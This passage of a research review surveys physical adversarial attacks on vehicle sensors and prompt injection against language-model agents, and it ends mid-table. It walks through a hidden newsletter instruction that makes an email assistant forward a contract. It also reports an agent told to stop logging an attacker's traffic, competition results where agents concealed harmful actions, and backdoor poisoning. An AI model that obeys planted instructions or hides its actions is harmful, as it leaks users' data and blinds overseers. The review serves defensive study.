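Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. Zimmer and colleagues used this to change how a sign looks to a camera without touching it. They printed a pattern of small squares on transparent film, put the film in front of an infrared lamp and projected the pattern onto the sign. The camera records the sign as brighter and redder except where the squares block the light. To simulate the effect, the researchers added to each colour channel a fraction of the pixel's red value, which they had measured at different levels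 of daylight.

They found the pattern with a query attack that moves some of the squares at random and keeps the new arrangement if the loss improves. The equipment cost less than $50 and fitted in a box about 20 centimetres long.

In an outdoor car park, nine of ten patterns caused the model to misclassify one speed limit sign as a lower limit, and all ten caused it to misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The team then drove a camera past the signs at 30 km/h, and the attack succeeded in 84% to 98% of the images, depending on its goal.

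These high rates depend on the conditions. The lamp produced clear patterns only up to about 1,100 lux of ambient light on the sign. Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on the sunny afternoons when they tested their cars, so the infrared attack works mainly at dusk, at night or in deep shade. It also requires a camera without an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues argue that many modern cars have such cameras, but the models they attacked were research networks, not a carmaker's software.

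*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes two other attacks that use light. In one, flickering LEDs leave stripes in an image because the camera records it row by row. In the other, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, causing a classifier to read it as 80. A standard that listed only sticker patterns would not cover either attack.

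### False points for a lidar

A lidar measures distance by timing the return of its laser pulses. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and the pulse travels out and back, so each nanosecond of delay corresponds to about 15 centimetres of distance. If an attacker's pulse reaches the sensor 200 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point 30 metres away, even if the road there is empty. Enough false points in the right arrangement can lead the detection model to report a vehicle.

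Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, by Hallyburton and colleagues, which keeps false lidar points consistent with the camera image. This gets around checking the lidar against a camera, which should otherwise make an attack harder. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so false points along the line of sight to a real car can agree with the image and still put the car in the wrong place. Hallyburton's team evaluated the attack on five models that combined the two sensors in three different ways, and on three lidar-only designs. A design standard that only required a second sensor would therefore not be enough to prevent this kind of attack.

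An attacker can sometimes use an object instead of a laser. The same survey describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which detection models classified 3D-printed polyhedrons as vehicles.

### Four levels of evidence

Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose four levels of "concreteness" for judging how close such findings come to a threat on the road.

| Level | What somebody has shown | Example |
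|---|---|---|
| I | A weakness in an algorithm that vehicles use, on an unrelated task | An attack on face detection |
| II | The weakness on a driving task | Graffiti that makes a model misclassify a sign |
| III | The weakness on a driving task, with experiments in a vehicle or similar testbed | Altered signs shown to a car in a safe setting |
| IV | A reported vulnerability in an automated vehicle on the road | Only incidents with probably benign causes |

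A weakness can appear at a high level even if no one has found it at a lower one. Most of the attacks in their tables are at level II. The infrared study falls between II and III, since the camera was in a moving car but the model was not the car's own.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its altered speed-limit signs, made without access to the car's model, consistently fooled a production car in real driving conditions. This single result shows that the attack is possible, but not how common the weakness is.

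Wang and colleagues measured that on four car models from 2023 and 2024, which they borrowed or rented. They reproduced three published hiding attacks, including RP2, and designed each one on two public detection models. They printed the results for stop signs and 25 mph signs, then drove the cars past them at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, three times for each combination. The attacks worked in 2 of 30 combinations, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on detection models the attacks weren't designed on.

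Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The car's speed-limit function resisted every attack. One of the successful attacks, RP2, had the lowest transfer rate in the original papers. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, worked on none of the cars. Results on research models were a poor guide even to which attack would be most dangerous. The individual rates are rough, with three runs per combination, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

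A newer attack, DiffSign, did much better. It makes a system detect a sign that isn't there (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). DiffSign uses a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions, to draw something like graffiti or a logo. The algorithm adjusts the random noise from which the picture develops until a sign detector gives a high score to, for example, "stop sign". A second model scores how well the picture matches a description that leaves out the sign's obvious features, such as the word "STOP".

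Ma and colleagues printed the DiffSign pictures as 60-centimetre posters and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. A research detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of the images overall, but the rate for the stop-sign poster fell to 47.8% at night. They then drove two commercial cars past posters, ten times in each arrangement. The posters were meant to make one car detect a 5 km/h limit and the other a children-crossing sign, and the attack succeeded in 97% of the runs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one.

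This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Ma's team tested fake signs and the earlier study tested hidden ones. Ma's team also tested only two cars, with one type of sign on each, which is weak evidence about the whole market. But a committee that concluded from the 2024 figures that commercial cars were safe from printed patterns would have been wrong within about a year.

### Why results on research models may not carry over

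An outsider has to rely on an attack transferring from another model to the carmaker's, which may have been trained on different images or have a different design. Commercial systems also do more than classify single images. To study the sign memory described earlier, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

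Their formulas convert success in single images into success over a whole approach. Suppose the camera can detect the sign from distance d, the car travels at speed v, and it needs time t to detect and store a sign. The car then has about d/(vt) chances. If testers divide the distance into n equal segments and measure a success rate fᵢ in each, the rates for hiding and appearing attacks are

$$H=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad A=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

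With white-box access, Wang and colleagues' version of RP2 hid the stop sign in 56.8% of images on average. It almost always worked beyond 20 metres, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. For a car at 30 mph, the formula gives a success rate of about 15% per approach if the car needs a full second to store a sign, and about 2% if it needs half a second. Averaging over several speeds and storage times gives the 6.6% mentioned earlier. Expectation over transformation optimises a pattern for average performance, but hiding a sign from these cars requires the pattern to work at every distance.

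The effect can reverse the ranking of two attacks. One research group had proposed both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. In white-box tests that counted single images, the hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as the appearing attack. Over a whole approach, the hiding attack had an estimated success rate of 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the appearing attack.

However, memory can't fully explain why the cars resisted the attacks. The one car that had lost the sign from memory after 20 seconds resisted every attack, while the car fooled by two attacks did store signs. Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor, and they could not inspect the software to look for others. An assessor who found that a car resisted ten stickers would likewise struggle to say why, or whether it would resist an eleventh.

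### From a misread sign to a wrong manoeuvre

Both studies of commercial cars judged an attack's success by the dashboard display. When an attack hid the stop sign, the sign didn't appear on the display. Neither measured whether a car ran a stop sign or braked for a fake one. In a car with a human driver, the immediate effect may be only a missing or incorrect reminder.

In the title of a 2023 computer-vision conference paper, several members of Wang's team asked whether physical adversarial examples "really matter" to autonomous driving. The answer depends partly on braking distance. A car travelling at 30 mph that slows at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs 30 metres to stop. If an attack hides a stop sign until the car is 25 metres away, the car can still stop by braking a little harder. If the system detects a fake stop sign only from 15 metres away, the car may pass the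 sign before it can complete a normal stop.

Ma and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each attack from random starting positions. The simulated car stopped for the DiffSign poster every time and never stopped for the posters from three older attacks. They attribute the difference mainly to range. In their outdoor tests, the DiffSign poster worked from 30 metres, while one of the older posters worked only from about 15. The simulation supports this explanation, but it can't show what a production car would do.

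Other parts of a vehicle may correct the error, for instance by comparing the sign with a map, but the result isn't necessarily safe. Zimmer and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that a car whose camera reports a 20 km/h limit where its map says 80 will probably brake, which may be what the attacker wanted. Anyone testing a complete vehicle therefore has to define failure by what the vehicle does, and vehicle-level scenario tests have to make that definition explicit.

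### Has anyone attacked a car on the road?

There appears to be no documented case of a malicious attack of this kind on a road vehicle. Fernández Llorca and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people generally assume real incidents with vision systems are benign. Their clearest entry at level IV is a Tesla's crash with a truck, which they say probably had a benign cause. Gupta and Passerone, writing in 2026, cite a fatal Tesla crash in Florida and a self-driving Uber's collision with a pedestrian in Arizona as evidence of weak perception, not of attacks.

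The absence of known cases is only partly reassuring. An attacker can peel off a sticker, and an infrared lamp leaves no mark on the sign. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that crash investigators may need the manufacturer's help and special software to interpret a car's records, and that many investigators lack training in automated systems. An attack could therefore be mistaken for an ordinary failure. It is also possible that nobody has tried such an attack, since covering or removing a sign is easier. The absence of known cases is consistent with both explanations, so a regulator can't derive a reliable attack rate from it.

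### Faces and people

The same methods apply to cameras that watch people. Zimmer and colleagues mention earlier work that used hidden infrared patterns to evade face recognition. Gupta and Passerone describe how Zhu and colleagues used a pattern resembling a QR code to hide pedestrians from infrared detectors at a range of viewing angles.

When a door opens for employees recognised by a camera, an impostor can choose where to stand, and the indoor lighting barely changes. A pattern meant to fool the camera therefore has to work under far fewer viewing conditions than a sticker on a road sign, which cameras see from moving cars. If the system checks five images and opens the door after any match, a pattern with an independent 50% chance of working in each image will succeed about 97% of the time. Someone who wants to pass a surveillance camera unrecognised needs the pattern to work in all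 five images, and the chance of that is about 3%. The door's owner can make impersonation harder by requiring several matches in a row, but this will also turn away more employees.

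## Text and images that mislead language models and agents

To fool a camera, a sticker on a road sign has to still work after printing, at a distance and in changing light, whereas text reaches a language model exactly as the attacker wrote it. The model may also control an agent, a program that searches files, runs code or sends messages according to the model's output. A sign reader's mistake produces a wrong label, which other parts of the car may still correct, but an agent's mistake can be a completed action, such as a payment to the wrong account.

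### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has converted into numbers. Given the tokens so far, t₁ to tₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

$$P(t_{n+1}\mid t_1,t_2,\dots,t_n)$$

The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation. If the developer's instructions take up 200 tokens, the user's request 15 and an e-mail 300, the model receives a single sequence of 515 tokens. Developers usually insert markers to show where each part begins and train the model to give their own instructions priority over anything in the e-mail. But the markers are tokens too, and how strongly they affect the output depends on what the model has learned. The calculation itself doesn't prevent the e-mail's 300 tokens from determining what the model does next.

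In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written website runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the website's own commands separate from the visitor's text, so the database never runs that text. A language model has no separate channel for data, so developers have no equivalent fix. They can make the model less likely to follow injected instructions, but David C thinks they may never be able to rule it out.

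### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the model. A customer might persuade a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules on discounts, for example. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the model will read later while working for somebody else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the application. The recruiter may never see the line. (Jailbreaking is the related practice of getting a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse.)

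Direct injection requires access to the system, and the operator can at least identify the account that sent the message. For indirect injection, an attacker only needs to leave text where an agent will read it. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) lists ways to hide such text, including white text on a white background, tiny fonts, document metadata and invisible characters.

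### How one e-mail becomes a leak

Suppose an assistant can read a user's inbox, search old messages and send e-mail to any address. A stranger sends the user what looks like a newsletter. White text near the bottom contains instructions for the assistant to find the latest supplier contract and forward it to an outside address.

The next morning, the user asks for a summary of new mail. The model outputs a request to open the inbox, and the surrounding program carries it out. The program extracts the newsletter's characters and ignores their colour, so the hidden paragraph enters the token sequence with the rest of the text. If the attack works, the model treats the paragraph as part of its task and outputs a request to search for the contract, then another to send it. The program confirms that the assistant may send e-mail and sends the contract. The model then writes an ordinary summary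 of the morning's mail, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

The model wrongly followed the paragraph, but the contract leaked only because the assistant had permission to send e-mail to any address. If the assistant had been able only to read, the same error might have produced nothing worse than a strange summary. If it had been able to write only to existing contacts, the contract would not have reached a stranger. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use.

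### Incidents in deployed products

In 2025, researchers disclosed a similar weakness, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely sold assistant that works with a company's e-mail and documents. Smith reports that a single e-mail could make the assistant leak sensitive data even if the user clicked nothing and never opened the message. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, and its discovery is not evidence that anyone used it to steal data.

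Actual attacks are less well documented. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (2026), Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point describes a firm that used agents to search its logs for signs of intrusion. Attackers used a free-text field in their web requests to tell the agent to stop recording traffic from their address for ten minutes. The agent did so, and the attack went unnoticed. Merveille doesn't name the firm, and Check Point sells protection against such attacks, so his account is weaker evidence than a published vulnerability.

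Smith also describes two attempts in court cases. Lawyers in Brazil put a command for the court's AI system in a petition, and the system flagged and blocked it. In Connecticut, a claimant who represented himself used white text in his filings to hide an instruction for any AI reviewer to agree with him. He lost his electronic filing privileges, although the court said it did not use AI to review filings.

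*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that the software security foundation OWASP still ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to language-model applications in August 2026, despite a limited number of incidents. As with road signs, the small number of known cases is hard to interpret, because victims have little to report when an agent hides what it has done.

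### Choosing words instead of pixels

The gradient methods described earlier rely on small steps. An attacker can raise a pixel's brightness from 0.50 to 0.51, but can't change the token "approve" slightly toward "reject". The model converts each token into a list of continuous numbers, so an attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient for those numbers. But following the gradient usually leads to numbers that don't match any real token, so the attacker has to try actual replacements and check the result.

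With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible sequences of 20 tokens. Automated attacks use gradients to find promising token replacements, or have another language model repeatedly rewrite the text and keep the versions that work best. People can also write effective attacks without mathematics, because the model responds to ordinary language. For instance, they may imitate the format of a developer's instructions or present a harmful action as a routine part of the task.

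Text also has no natural equivalent of the limit ε. Adding the word "not" changes few characters but can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. Someone trying to get a message past a spam filter must keep its meaning clear to human readers, which restricts the attack somewhat, but an attacker injecting instructions into a web page can write anything. An injection therefore doesn't fit the narrow definition of an adversarial example very well, and a tester has to define failure by what the agent does, such as sending a particular file, instead of by a label that should have stayed the same.

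### Instructions inside images

Many language models also accept images. An encoder turns parts of the image into lists of numbers, which typically enter the same sequence as the text. The model therefore has no firm boundary between instructions and images either.

The simplest way to put an instruction in an image is to write it there as text. A model that can read a road sign in a photograph can also read a sentence in an advertisement or in faint lettering that a person would overlook. A filter that checks only a web page's text will miss words that appear only in its images.

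An attacker can also alter an image's pixels so that the model responds as if it had received an instruction, although no words are visible. Pixel values are close to continuous, so gradient methods and limits on the size of the change apply again. The transfer studies described earlier leave it unclear how often such images would work on a model whose parameters the attacker doesn't have.

### What two public competitions found

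*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one, the attacker tried to make an assistant disclose another patient's medical records. Participants saw each response immediately and could revise their attacks. They made about 1.8 million attempts, competing for $171,800 in prizes.

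About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The paper reports higher success rates because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. By that measure, the success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect attacks. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so some of the gap may reflect which scenarios they attacked indirectly. Every model eventually failed in every scenario the organisers tested it on.

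The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, the figure approached 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the results apply to an attacker who has a good collection of attacks, not to a beginner.

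In a second competition, in late 2025, participants used only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Each attacker controlled one part of one outside source, such as an e-mail, a code comment or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply.

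The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the most resistant model failed in 13 of 37 scenarios. These figures can't be compared directly with the 27.1% from the first competition, because the denominator, the models and the definition of success changed. Dziemian and colleagues gave attackers unusual help by showing them the conversation and telling them exactly which action to trigger. They describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks in which the attacker injects a single text and can't follow up on the agent's response.

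Eight of the scenarios involved agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, with instructions placed in areas such as sidebars and advertisements. The attacks succeeded in 3.13% of attempts, compared with 4.82% for agents that received tool output as text and 2.51% for coding agents. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the screenshot attacks succeeded in 16.2% of attempts. These numbers measure how agents respond to text displayed on a page, not how effective hidden pixel changes would be.

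Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The difficulty of a fixed set of attacks therefore depends heavily on which model the attackers practised against. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten, so a tester who tries each attack once may record a pass by luck.

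Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection. Dziemian and colleagues had planned new scenarios for each round because fixed tests quickly go out of date, and attackers who adapt to a defence often beat it even when no failures had been reported.

### How the number of attempts changes the rate

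Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, an attacker with k attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks beat the model 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The attempts evidently aren't independent, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others and repeating similar attacks adds little. Testers therefore have to measure the rate for a hundred attempts, because they can't reliably calculate it from the rate for one.

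VentureBeat reported similar figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and later for Claude Opus 4.8. The results below for newer models come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
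| The same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, no added safeguards | 1 | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan indirect-injection test | 15 | 5.5% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5, same test | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier |
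| Claude Opus 5, same test | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark (Meta), same test | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), same test | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the setting mattered as much as the number of attempts, so a company that read only the coding result would badly misjudge the risk of letting the model operate a graphical interface.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's automated attacker generated the direct attacks. Both rates are averages over attacks and don't measure how often someone with fifteen attempts would succeed, so they don't contradict the 20% in Gray Swan's test. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026)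 gives OpenAI's figures as 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection, so about one direct attack in 10,000 and one indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

The best recent result is for agents that use a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If those were a random sample of the scenarios an agent might meet, a model vulnerable in about 2.3% of all such scenarios would still have a 5% chance of showing no failures in the test. Attackers also don't choose scenarios at random. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes.

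Most of these figures come from developers' own documents, even when Gray Swan built the test. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes indirect injection. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and keeps editorial control. That should make comparisons between developers easier to check.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model on examples of injected text and reward it for continuing the user's task. They can also mark outside content more clearly or add a second model that looks for attacks. These measures lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and the table suggests they help considerably. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by almost two-thirds.

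More capable models aren't reliably more resistant to injection. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. Differences in training seem to matter more than general ability.

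Even a low success rate can be too high if attacks take little effort. Someone who sends one e-mail containing a prompt injection to each of 1,000 companies, whose assistants each fail 0.2% of the time, can expect about two successes. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to hack an AI assistant had failed. He concluded that training had made such attacks much harder, but he still advised against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

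Resistance can also make an agent less useful. People often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as software installation steps, and a model that learns to ignore every instruction in outside text can't do that. Developers have to teach it to recognize which steps serve the user's request, and attackers will try to make their instructions look like they do. Detection models have a similar problem, since a stricter filter blocks more legitimate messages. Simple lists of forbidden phrases are worse still, according to David C, because an attacker can rephrase the same request in endless ways.

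### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Developers can instead assume that some injections will succeed and restrict the tools available to the agent. An ordinary program enforces the restriction, so the attacker's text can't override it. If the e-mail assistant has no permission to send messages, nothing written in the newsletter can make it send the contract. Repeated attempts don't weaken this protection, provided that the program enforcing it has no flaws.

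David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to search the user's contracts, so the assistant should lose that right once it opens a stranger's e-mail.

Other designs try to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. The program can fix the sequence of actions from the user's request before the model sees any outside text, so that the text can supply information but can't add a step. It can also use information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks combinations that a rule forbids, such as sending a confidential file to an address that appeared in an outside e-mail. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's version, FIDES, as preventing indirect injection deterministically,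 by fixed rules instead of a model's judgement.

All of these restrictions hinder legitimate work. Under the privilege rule, the assistant can't read a new customer's question, look up the answer in the company's files and reply. The company could have an employee approve such replies. Checking 40 a day for 15 seconds each would take only ten minutes, but an employee working that quickly may well approve a harmful reply. David C doesn't estimate how much usefulness these limits remove, and the loss will vary greatly between jobs. An agent that only summarises public web pages loses little, while one that handles a company's correspondence may lose much of its value.

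Permissions also can't block harm that uses only the tools the task requires. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mail. A fake marketing message tells the assistant to mark an e-mail about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An assistant that sorts mail needs permission to mark messages as read, and no permission setting can ensure that a summary is complete. The strict privilege rule would stop the assistant from marking the e-mail as read, but the assistant could then no longer sort mail from strangers. For this kind of harm, the user still depends on the model to resist the planted instructions.

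Monitoring can limit how many attempts an attacker gets. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their attacks and failed calls may reveal these attempts. If an operator blocks a sender after three suspicious messages, the attacker's success rate should be closer to the rate for three attempts than the rate for 200. But the attacker can switch to a new address or practise on their own copy of the product, where the operator won't see the failures.

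## How attacks are classified

A sticker that hides a stop sign and a newsletter that makes an assistant leak a contract are both adversarial inputs, but they call for different defences and tests. People who write laws, incident reports and test plans therefore sort attacks into classes. They use several schemes, which can put the same attack in different classes.

### The NIST taxonomy

The most detailed scheme, which Vassilev and colleagues published for NIST in March 2025, classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They intended it as a common vocabulary for later standards and guides, and it is not legally binding.

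A predictive system, such as a sign reader or a spam filter, assigns a class or estimates a number. A generative system produces text, images or other content. The two categories can overlap, since people also use language models for predictive tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

The life cycle has a training stage and a deployment stage. During training, an attacker may tamper with the data, labels, parameters or code. After deployment, the attacker usually has to attack through the system's inputs.

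Three of the goals come from ordinary computer security. An availability breakdown prevents other people from getting timely service. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the attacker wants. A privacy compromise, which security engineers usually call a breach of confidentiality, leaks restricted information such as training data or the model's parameters. Generative systems have a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's limits on the system's use, as jailbreaks do.

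Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities for predictive systems. An attacker may control the training data, the parameters, the source code or the inputs to the deployed model, or may only be able to send queries and read the answers. The sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction on attackers who can contribute training examples but can't choose their labels. For example, a malware author can upload files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software assigns the labels. For generative systems, the list includes resource control, which is the ability to change documents or web pages that the system will read later. Indirect prompt injection depends on this.

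The last dimension, knowledge, uses the white-box, gray-box and black-box categories described earlier. The table lists the attack classes that result.

| Heading | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data poisoning, clean-label poisoning, model poisoning, energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning, direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity | Evasion, black-box evasion, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoors, model poisoning | Direct and indirect prompt injection, data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, misaligned outputs |
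| Privacy | Model extraction, data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference | Direct and indirect prompt injection, backdoor poisoning, membership inference, prompt extraction, leaks from user interactions, training data attacks, data extraction, compromise of connected resources |
| Misuse | None | Direct prompt injection |
| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

The supply-chain row doesn't quite fit with the others because it describes a route into the system, while they describe goals. Prompt injection appears in several rows because it can serve different goals. For example, hidden text in a web page can make an assistant run a slow task before every answer, give a false summary or forward private e-mail.

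Each class has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, so two organisations can check that they mean the same attack. The index in Vassilev and colleagues omits two identifiers that the text uses for availability attacks, NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017. In June 2025, NIST also announced an error on the first page of the index.

### Where evasion stops

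Evasion leaves the model unchanged, while poisoning changes it during training. Availability poisoning makes the whole system less useful. In an early example that Vassilev and colleagues describe, attackers could send spam containing long runs of words from legitimate e-mail, and a filter trained on those messages would start blocking legitimate mail. Targeted poisoning causes errors on only a few inputs the attacker has chosen.

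Backdoor poisoning makes the model respond to a trigger. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to assign that class to any image with the patch.

Suppose a car misreads a stop sign that has a yellow square on it. An evasion attacker may have computed the square's exact pattern to exploit a weakness in the finished model. A poisoning attacker may instead have planted a backdoor a year earlier by adding pictures of signs with plain yellow squares to the training data, all labelled "25 mph limit". According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. Inspecting the sign may not reveal which attack was used. A tester searching for harmful patterns may never try a plain yellow square,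 so finding a backdoor may require examining the training data or trying to reconstruct the trigger from the model.

A confidentiality attack can succeed even if all the model's answers are correct. Membership inference determines whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. Model extraction recovers details of the model itself, sometimes enough to build a working copy.

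A copy of a model made through extraction can help an attacker evade the original. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who trained their own imitation of Proofpoint's e-mail protection system, studied it and used what they learned to get past the real one. An assessor who treated extraction only as a threat to trade secrets would miss this use.

Energy-latency attacks also fall outside evasion. The attacker crafts inputs that make the model take unusually long to respond or use much more power. The model's answers may still be right, but a car that recognises a stop sign two seconds late may already have passed it.

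### Four other schemes

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act lists the attacks that providers of high-risk systems must address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples or model evasion (inputs designed to cause a mistake), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18282, repeats this list in its scope. Model flaws are weaknesses rather than attacks. The list doesn't include prompt injection.

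MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, organised by the attacker's immediate aims and the techniques that serve them. It includes the Proofpoint case and successful evasions of malware detectors made by Palo Alto Networks and Cylance. Vassilev and colleagues point out that these attacks were demonstrations by researchers and didn't lead to attacks in the wild. ATLAS is therefore partly a record of what researchers have shown to be possible, and the number of entries for a technique doesn't measure how often criminals use it.

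OWASP publishes lists for developers and testers, including the ranking mentioned earlier that puts prompt injection first. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists key threats separately for predictive, generative and agentic systems. The predictive list includes evasion, and the generative list includes prompt injection. The agentic list includes goal hijacking, unauthorised use of tools and persistent memory poisoning, where an attacker plants something in an agent's memory that affects its later work.

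*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), published by ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications, sets out an ontology of threats. An ontology records what kind of thing each item is, such as forgery being a kind of manipulation and manipulation a kind of threat. It also records how items are related, such as a threat agent attacking a weakness in a particular asset. ETSI classifies attacks on AI by whether the attacker forces the model to "do", "learn" or "reveal" the wrong things.

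| Scheme | How it groups attacks | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | System type, stage, goal, capability and knowledge | Shared vocabulary |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Part of the system under attack, with a residual item for flaws | Legal duty |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' aims and techniques | Record of attacker behaviour |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Type of system, then threat | Checklist for testers |
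| ETSI | Relations between threats, agents, weaknesses and assets | Shared vocabulary |

### Four attacks under five schemes

The next table applies the schemes to four attacks. Some entries are a matter of judgement, especially for Article 15(5), which describes each kind of attack in a few words at most.

| Scheme | Sticker on a stop sign | Invisible change to an image file | Instruction hidden in a web page | Trigger planted in training data |
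|---|---|---|---|---|
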